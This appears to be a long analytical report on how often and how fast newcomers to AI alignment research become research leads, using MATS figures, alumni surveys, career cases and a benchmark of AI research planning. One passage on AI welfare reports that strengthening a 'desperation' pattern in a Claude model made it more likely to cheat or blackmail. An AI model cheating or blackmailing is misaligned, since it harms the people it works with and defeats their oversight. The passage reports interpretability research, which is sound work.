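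Kidd, who has seen hundreds of fellows pass through MATS, regards the best-known cases as exceptions. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution mentioned Nanda and Chris Olah as people who had broken into the field very young, Kidd called them prodigies and put Hobbhahn in a similar class. Kidd said MATS's main job with such people is to get out of their way. This is some evidence that such careers are rare, although Kidd was speaking after these people had succeeded, when prodigies are easier to recognise.

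### The 10% who founded something

The closest thing to a published base rate is MATS's figure for founders, which has stayed at 10% while its description has changed. In the call for its ninth programme, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. In a fundraising appeal, Kidd wrote that 10% of the same alumni had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". In its summer 2026 call, MATS gave the figure as around 10% of alumni, without mentioning the 2025 cut-off or whether the start-ups were still active. MATS restored both conditions in its autumn 2026 call.

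These wordings describe different things. "Active" leaves out founders whose organisations have closed, so it understates how many people tried. "Teams" could include someone who started a group inside an existing employer, which "start-ups" would leave out. Ten per cent of all 446 alumni at the time would be about 45 people, but ten per cent of those who finished before 2025 would be fewer. MATS probably made one rounded count and described it loosely.

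None of the wordings measures research leadership. MATS now has a track for founders, and its *Founding & Field-Building* welcomes people without a traditional research background. One possible project is to match thousands of people in a contacts database with companies that might hire them. Someone could build a useful organisation that way without choosing a research question. On the other hand, Nanda, Lindsey and Bhatt became leads without founding anything. The share of alumni who lead research could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

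The figure also doesn't show how long alumni took to found an organization. Hobbhahn founded Apollo within about a year of his fellowship, but an alumnus who waited three years would count equally.

MATS is also selective and has become much more so. According to Kidd, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Even an accurate rate of early leadership among the early fellows might not apply to later ones, and it would apply even less to everyone who tries to enter the field.

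### What the alumni surveys asked

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It warns that the survey was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. In its analysis of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) recommends treating the survey results as an upper bound.

The bias could be large. For example, if 20 of the 123 respondents (16%) were research leads and none of the other alumni were, the rate among all 446 alumni would be 4.5%.

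The published survey results cover respondents' publications, funding, employers and opinions of what MATS had done for them. They don't show how many respondents were leads, whether a particular alumnus directs anyone, when they started doing so, or how much alignment work and other research they had done before then.

Even the results on employers are hard to use. The table lists 83% to 100% of each cohort as working at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists all 18 members of the newest group at frontier labs, which seems implausible so soon after their fellowships.

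The publication figures are more informative because they show how much the passage of time matters. About 36% of respondents from the two newest groups had published something since MATS, compared with about 77% from the earlier groups in the table. Leading a team usually takes longer than publishing a paper, so a single leadership rate for all 123 people would depend heavily on how many had finished recently.

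An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. It listed founding an organisation only as an example in an optional question about other outcomes, with a note that most people would probably leave the question blank. Several respondents still mentioned starting research organisations. At the time, 29% of respondents were doing independent alignment research, which seldom involves directing a team.

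### Age and degrees

MATS fellows are older and more varied in age than the phrase "early career" suggests. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that their median age is 27. The youngest are 18, the minimum age, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Barnes was 24 or 25 when she started ARC Evals, younger than the typical fellow is now.

Fairly few fellows have had a doctorate. In summer 2023, 13% did, and MATS reported that 88% had at least a bachelor's degree and 30% were students. The next winter, according to MATS, 10% had a doctorate and 48% were still studying for a degree. Kidd's more recent figure for doctorates is about 15%.

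In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a doctorate. Some may have finished it after their fellowship, or people with doctorates may have been more likely to respond.

Someone who joins at the median age and leads a team three years later will be about 30. If they did a doctorate first, they might have seven or eight years of research experience by then. Reports that fellows rise quickly therefore need to include how long fellows had done research before joining, as well as their time in alignment.

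### A rough range

The September 2025 count included about 620 technical staff. About 103 of them would be leads if there were five contributors per lead, or about 33 if there were 18. As a rough estimate, the seven people in the table who took charge after about three years or less would make up 7% to 21% of all leads. The true share is probably higher, since other people must have risen quickly without being profiled.

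That figure is the share of leads who rose quickly. To estimate the share of newcomers who become leads quickly, suppose the field grows by 25% a year and employers fill every new lead post by choosing at random among their contributors. With five contributors per lead, each contributor has a 5% chance a year, or 14% over three years. With 18 contributors per lead, the chance is 1.4% a year, or 4% over three years.

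Employers who prefer seniority or hire experienced outsiders would reduce those chances for newcomers, while faster growth would raise them. A range of one in 25 to one in seven is plausible for people who get a job and stay in it, but it is based on assumptions about hiring rather than career records. MATS's 10% falls within that range, but this is weak support because the MATS figure counts founders.

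### What the cases have in common

Several conditions recur in these careers, though none was present in every case: open questions, first experiments that needed few resources, a trusted mentor, early funding, and someone who wanted to use the results.

Barnes, Greenblatt and Hubinger each worked on questions that few people had studied. But when Lindsey began leading a team at Anthropic, the company had been publishing on SAEs for about two years and already had many interpretability researchers. A growing company can need more team leads even when the area is no longer new.

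Experiments that need little time or compute let people show what they can do before anyone gives them a team. Cunningham's group could train an SAE in under an hour, and later researchers reproduced emergent misalignment in tiny models. Bhatt's main control project took 16 or 17 months, but he still became a lead, at an organisation that could watch him work throughout.

Most of the ten had worked with someone whose opinion employers or funders trusted. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, where he met Hubinger, who was one of his mentors and later one of his donors. Ho is the closest to an exception, since his public record shows no alignment mentor, but his co-founder Tom McGrath was an interpretability veteran.

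It is unclear how well a trusted reference predicts good research. MATS found in its selection analysis that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than other kinds of reference. Having such a reference was only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows, and other information in the application mostly accounted for that relationship. All the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Well-connected newcomers may therefore get chances that equally good newcomers without connections do not.

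Early grants paid for the first teams at Apollo and Redwood. Nanda didn't need a grant to get his post, because he took over a team that Google DeepMind already funded. Cadenza Labs, which needed funding, was still looking for it even after Hobbhahn had recommended its line of work.

Some AI companies and governments soon wanted to use the results of evaluations. AI control had no such demand when it began, and its founders at first expected to join AI companies to get it adopted.

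A condition can be common among leads without helping anyone become a lead. For example, every MATS fellow has a mentor, but most fellows have not founded anything. Measuring how much a mentor matters would require comparing newcomers who had a mentor with similar newcomers who didn't, including those who never led.

### How to measure the rate

To calculate a proper rate, researchers would need to follow everyone who began alignment work in a given year for five years, including those who left. They would record the month in which each person first chose the research questions for at least two other people. They would also record when each person first did research of any kind, so that a neuroscientist and a recent graduate didn't look equally new to research.

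To measure how common early leadership is, researchers must also track the people who leave the field. Suppose 100 people start and 40 leave without leading anyone. If 9 of the remaining 60 are leads after three years, the rate is 15% among those who stayed but 9% among everyone who started. Someone considering the career needs the second number because they can't know in advance whether they will stay.

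MATS is well placed to do this. The response rate in its 2024 survey implies about 157 alumni from its first four programmes, and by autumn 2028 all of them will have finished at least five years earlier. If 10% had become leads within five years, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from 30%. Team pages and announcements would supply many of the dates, and former colleagues could help with people who had left.

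The same records could show whether the fellowship makes people more likely to become leads. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. People on the waiting list who never got a place were probably similar to the fellows who barely got in. If the two groups became leads at the same rate, the fellowship would mostly be selecting people who would have become leads anyway.

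Only Hobbhahn, Bloom and Bhatt are known to have been MATS fellows, so a study of fellows alone would still miss most of the careers in the table. The cohort should also include people who went straight to frontier labs, nonprofits or doctoral programmes that year.

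## Does early leadership depend on new subfields?

Several of the newcomers who led research early did so in areas with almost no senior people, so the supply of young research leads might depend on new areas continuing to open. A testable version of this claim is that newcomers would wait longer for their first lead role if no new subfields opened but hiring and funding continued as before.

A new subfield mainly affects who gets lead posts. It adds to their number only if it attracts people or money that would otherwise have stayed out of alignment. Suppose a field has 600 people, with five contributors for each of its 100 leads, and adds 150 people in a year at the same ratio. It needs 25 more leads, whatever the recruits work on. If 48 of the recruits enter a new area, 8 of the new lead posts are in that area, where nobody has seniority. If the area never opens, the same 8 posts appear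 in older areas, where an employer who values tenure would give them to long-serving contributors.

Early leadership could also come from growth in the field's total staff and funding, from the rapid growth of particular teams, or from individual ability. Each explanation implies something different about older areas.

| Explanation | What one would see in older areas | What would count against it |
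|---|---|---|
| New subfields | Longer waits than in new areas that grow equally fast | Equally quick promotion in both |
| Total headcount and money | Waits that follow the whole field's growth | Well-funded organisations with few new lead posts |
| Growth of particular teams | Quick promotion wherever a team grows fast | Fast-growing teams that add few leads or hire them from outside |
| Individual ability | Exceptional people who lead early there too | Early leads becoming rare once an area stops growing |

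More than one of these can be true of the same person. Neel Nanda, for example, was an able researcher in a fast-growing area who took over a post someone else had left.

### Money and fast-growing teams

Money alone currently explains little about early leadership. On The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had huge sums to give and that about a dozen venture-capital firms focused on AI safety. METR and other employers have said they lack suitable people, not money. More funding wouldn't quickly create many lead posts, though a fall in funding could still eliminate them.

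Growth in the field's total headcount doesn't explain much early leadership either. At about 25% growth a year, a contributor would wait about eight years to lead if leadership went strictly by seniority, but the quickest contributors took two or three. Either employers largely ignore tenure, or those people worked in parts of the field that grew much faster than average.

Kidd reported that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI was doubling. Growth this fast can create leadership positions without a new subfield. Kidd said such teams need recruits who can quickly become managers, research leads or even heads of new teams. Jack Lindsey's rise at Anthropic fits this explanation well.

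Large teams under one lead reduce the effect. With 18 contributors per lead, a team of 19 that triples to 57 adds only two leads.

Frontier labs also fill some safety jobs with their own engineers. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS found that these companies distinguish safety research from implementation, the work of building safety methods into commercial models without making the models worse at anything else. They staff implementation mostly with existing employees because the work takes years of industry experience to learn. A lab can therefore add many safety staff without opening many jobs to people from fellowships.

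Tripling can't last long. A team of 40 that tripled every year would have 1,080 people after three years, compared with about 620 in the whole technical field in September 2025. A growing team also needs questions worth working on, which Redwood Research lacked during its first expansion. A lab can avoid this shortage for longer because new problems keep appearing in its own models, but a large team still needs new lines of work for its new leads to run.

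### Theories from other sciences

The people who open new subfields often already have research experience. Timaeus and Simplex, two small organisations, each began when someone applied an older mathematical theory to neural networks.

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to work on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, and a related approach called developmental interpretability. Most mechanistic interpretability examines trained networks, whereas developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Timaeus's founders thought that much of this structure might appear in phase transitions, when the network reorganises fairly suddenly. If so, researchers who could detect a transition might catch a dangerous ability or value as it formed. In its launch announcement, Timaeus acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common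 such transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. It planned to start with small systems in which researchers could prove that the transitions existed.

Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while on a fellowship under Evan Hubinger that began with the winter 2022–23 cohort. He then helped organise two conferences that led to the new agenda. He was running an organisation within about a year of the first alignment work in his public biography, as quickly as Marius Hobbhahn.

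Hoogland may not have been Timaeus's research lead, though. Its research director was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and an expert in singular learning theory. Timaeus says two of its first papers were mostly or entirely complete before it launched. Hoogland was first author of a 2024 paper on how a model acquires the ability to learn from its prompt, but first authorship doesn't show who chose the question. The organisation's first funding, a $142,000 grant, came mainly from four donors, including Hubinger and Kidd, who both knew Hoogland's work through MATS.

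Simplex started in 2024 with two experienced scientists, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai. They apply computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system has to remember of the past to predict the future as well as possible. For example, to predict the repeating sequence A, B, C, a predictor only has to know which of three positions it has reached. For harder sequences, it has to track more states and how likely each one is. Riechers and Shai work out mathematically what an ideal predictor would have to track, then look for the same structure inside a trained model. Most of the theory isn't specific to neural networks, so it should remain useful if developers change how they build models.

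Riechers came across the theory as an undergraduate around 2005 and later did his doctorate under Jim Crutchfield, who leads its development. According to MATS, he then spent five years as a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), he said he had been about to take a job that would have led to a tenured post in Spain. People suggested MATS to him but warned that it might be too junior. He joined in early 2024 and found it valuable because machine learning was his weak point. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and, according to MATS, more than a decade of experience in neuroscience. He was training rats in a lab when ChatGPT overturned his ideas about what intelligence requires.

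Riechers had worked on applying his theory to AI for only about a year when Simplex started, but he had been doing research since at least 2016. Counting only his time in alignment would make him look like a beginner. Founding Simplex also didn't immediately make either man a research lead in the strict sense, since Simplex had only two staff in the September 2025 count. Simplex has since become the largest safety effort at the Astera Institute, according to Astera's *AI Safety*.

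Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student, had a part in both organisations. He was on the founding team of Timaeus and contacted Riechers unexpectedly to argue that computational mechanics could help make AI safe. Riechers thought the idea sounded crazy, and had to be talked out of his view that a theory about processes that unfold over time couldn't apply to networks that pass information in one direction. Gietelink Oldenziel had also been discussing the idea with Shai. Someone early in a research career can therefore help start a research area by seeing which older theory to try, even if more experienced people lead the work.

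### Who leads AI welfare research

AI welfare research asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what developers should do while nobody knows. It isn't really part of alignment, but the two overlap because researchers in both areas study what goes on inside models. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team found 171 patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence what the model does, though the team did not claim that Claude feels anything. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat or blackmail, while strengthening the one for calm made it less likely to.

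AI welfare research grew quickly after Anthropic hired Kyle Fish. He joined its alignment science team in mid-September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, and 80,000 Hours describes him as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on the subject. In 2025 a group of funders issued the first large call for research on AI consciousness and moral status, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. By early 2026, three fellowship programmes, including MATS, were training people in the area. It had open questions, money, mentors and an AI company that wanted the results, much as evaluations did in 2023.

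Most leaders in AI welfare already had substantial careers when they entered the field, which suggests that a new subfield is not enough to turn newcomers into leads. Fish, now Anthropic's model welfare lead, had co-founded three organisations, two of them outside AI, according to MATS's *Kyle Fish*. Eleos AI, one of the three, hired the cognitive scientist and machine-learning researcher Dillon Plunkett as its chief scientist in early 2026. Jeff Sebo directs a centre at New York University that also studies the moral status of animals. Henry Shevlin, who was due to join Google DeepMind in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, had been associate director of a Cambridge research centre, according to Braun and Brains' *AI Is Getting Philosophical*.

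Another recent arrival is Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Tufts University who has studied consciousness throughout his career. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* described his new organisation, Bicameral Labs, which aims to build AI that is very unlikely to be conscious. Hoel thinks this would also help with alignment, because an AI that knew it had no experiences would have no moral argument for putting its own interests first. The article found the technical plans sketchy but took them seriously, largely because of Hoel's expertise. A 24-year-old with the same plans would probably have found it harder to get people to consider them.

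Cameron Berg is closer to a newcomer. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that in early 2026 he founded Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on AI consciousness. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that he and Berg were both in MATS's first programme, so Berg had worked on alignment for about four years when he founded the nonprofit.

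The likely reason for the difference is that philosophers and neuroscientists had studied consciousness for decades before anyone hired them to study it in AI. Their experience was immediately useful and gave them an advantage over newcomers. Newman gave a similar explanation for the lack of an early advantage in neural stem cell research. By contrast, few people had comparable experience to bring to AI control in 2023.

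Funders also look for credentials. Longview Philanthropy offered three kinds of grant in 2026, one of which required applicants to have the highest degree in a relevant field, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. The other two were for people moving into the area and for projects, including new organisations, so newcomers could still apply.

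### Recent leads in older and newer areas

A direct test would compare people who recently became leads in older areas with those who recently became leads in newer ones. Public records give usable dates for only a few of the people who became leads in 2025 and 2026.

| Lead role | Area | Since first alignment work | In the area | Research of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, UK AISI, by April 2025 | Interpretability (older) | About 2 years | 1 to 2 years | At least 2 years |
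| Lindsey, Anthropic, by late 2025 | Interpretability (older) | About 2 years | About 2 years | Much longer, including a doctorate |
| Bhatt, Redwood, by March 2025 | AI control (newer) | At most 2½ years | Under 1½ years | Not public |
| Berg, Reciprocal Research, early 2026 | AI welfare (newer) | About 4 years | Not public | At least 4 years |
| Hoel, Bicameral Labs, by November 2026 | AI welfare (newer) | Little or none known | Not public | Many years |

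Bloom and Lindsey became leads in the older area about as soon after starting alignment work as Bhatt did in a newer one. Berg took longer than all three. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that newcomers need a new subfield to become leads early.

Five people are too few to settle this question, however, and the table leaves out colleagues who started at the same time and are still waiting to lead. Berg was already running some projects at the company AE Studio, so his first lead role may have come earlier. It isn't public whether he or Hoel directs two other people. Both quick promotions in interpretability happened at organisations that were expanding or only about two years old, so team growth explains them at least as well as the subfield being new.

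The answer also depends on what counts as a subfield. Mechanistic interpretability was at least five years old by 2025, but Bloom and Lindsey had worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, which were hardly older than AI control. A new technique probably does give newcomers an opening within an old area, because nobody has years of experience with it. But if every new technique counts as a subfield, the claim can no longer be tested, because almost any early lead will seem to confirm it.

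Ability is hard to separate from the other possible causes of early leadership. Nanda and Bloom kept their teams after sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results, and Shlegeris was already directing people before AI control existed, so their success didn't depend on one area staying new. But someone who already has a team, a reputation and a salary can change direction more easily than an equally able contributor. Able people also create new subfields, as Barnes, Shlegeris and Greenblatt did. In those cases, the founders' ability explains both the new subfield and their early leadership, and a year without new subfields might simply be a year with few such founders.

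The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a new area speeds up newcomers' careers when experience from elsewhere is of limited use in it and someone is hiring. AI control at Redwood met both conditions, while AI welfare met only the second, and its leaders mostly have long careers. Interpretability at Anthropic shows that a fast-growing team can promote people quickly in an area that is no longer new. If new areas stopped opening, waits for leadership roles would probably lengthen most at employers that reward tenure and grow at about the field's average rate.

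A large lab could test this with its own records. It could divide everyone who joined in the same year between older and newer lines of research, then compare how long each group took to start directing two people. Because everyone would have the same employer, differences in pay, prestige and hiring standards would matter much less.

### New agendas or existing ones

Kidd thinks a strong iterator, someone good at advancing an existing line of experiments, should not drop that work to look for a new paradigm. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd called such a switch "strictly counterproductive on the margin", arguing that the field's central approaches are still its best bets and need more people. Kidd also wants the field to pursue a variety of approaches, since the central ones may fail, and expects experienced researchers to supply most of the new ideas. Kidd named Hoogland and Riechers among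 the connectors who had come through MATS.

This is sensible advice for most individuals. Someone who is good at experiments and follows it will probably do useful work sooner than someone who spends two years on an idea that fails. But if nearly everyone follows it, more people compete for lead posts in established areas. MATS's report on its late-2025 interviews, for which Kidd provided guidance, instead suggests that training people who can set new agendas may be worth more than training more people for existing ones.

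Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic about what extra leaders achieve. He argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with a vision usually starts a new research direction and does little to speed up anyone else. If he is right, early leaders with separate agendas give the field more attempts at the problem but don't bring any one attempt closer to success.

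More attempts can still be valuable. If ten agendas each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. Real agendas share assumptions and tend to fail together, so the benefit would be smaller. Ten attempts that each need fifteen years also don't help if only five years are available. That is why Soares saw the lack of stacking as a reason to think alignment needs a lot of time.

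Researchers within a subfield build on one another's work, as they did with sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment. Soares might reply that he was talking about people with their own vision, not about incremental progress. In that case, his observation applies much more to founders than to the contributors who join them.

A new organisation is betting that separate agendas can help each other too. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had together founded Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution because a start-up was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research.

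Resolution gives debate as an example of how game theory and learning theory might combine. Debate is a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Game theory may show that honesty is the best strategy for both sides, but that only helps if ordinary training reaches that strategy, and learning theory could show whether it does. Resolution's founders think such connections are easy to miss when separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months. They base this on their experience of working together, but they have not yet shown that a merged organisation gets results faster.

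Growth at Resolution will create lead posts without a new subfield, but newcomers will get few of them. The organization plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom to choose directions and hire people, mostly in existing areas. With five directors, each would have roughly 8 to 16 people, enough to need further leads below them. But the founders don't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could harm opportunities for that group.

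### When AI runs the experiments

Automation could change how new subfields open and how people learn to lead. Employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with research judgement who can direct AI systems. They had found that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, which juniors often accept.

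*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well AI systems plan experiments. It gave models eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited for the study attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

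They then compared how much computing each researcher needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so if the expert needed 40 hours to reach some score, Opus would typically need about 17. The size of this lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

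Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal doesn't test the first, because every task came with a problem. In the main experiment, the tasks also came with a clear way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for methods with a component that was new to the literature, and found none. The human experts didn't produce any either, so this is better evidence about what the tasks rewarded than about a gap between people and AI.

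Safety research may be harder to automate than these tasks because success is often difficult to measure. A developer of *Taste*, a benchmark of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, distinguishes between taste where results are easy to verify and taste where they aren't, and says it is unclear how far progress on one hard-to-verify benchmark carries over to others.

Cheaper experiments could open new areas faster. For the price of one expert's run, someone with a promising question could pay for about 32 runs with Opus, and might have a first result before a funder answered a grant application. This would help people who can choose good questions but have no team. But others could follow just as quickly. Small groups kept up with Anthropic on sparse autoencoders for about eight months, and if everyone had capable agents, such a period might last only weeks.

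An area that opens this way may also need few people. If two researchers and their agents can do what used to take a team of twelve, the area produces results but no research leads in the strict sense, because nobody directs two other people. Early leadership could become rarer even as young researchers gain more control over what they study.

The larger risk is to the supply of future leads. Suppose an organisation hires ten contributors a year and one in five becomes a lead after three years, which gives it two new leads a year. If it cuts its intake to four, it will still get two new leads a year for the next three years, then fewer than one. By then, the people it needed will be working elsewhere. Resolution's founders write that people develop research judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, but they don't plan to offer beginners that mentoring. They suggest that the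 field create positions similar to postdocs for younger researchers with their own agendas.

Kidd is more hopeful about young people, who have often used the newest tools constantly and may be better with them as a result. The TasteVal transcripts also point to a skill that juniors could still demonstrate. The best human experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A newcomer who catches a false result that an agent accepted gives an employer good evidence of judgement, at least until models learn to check their own results.
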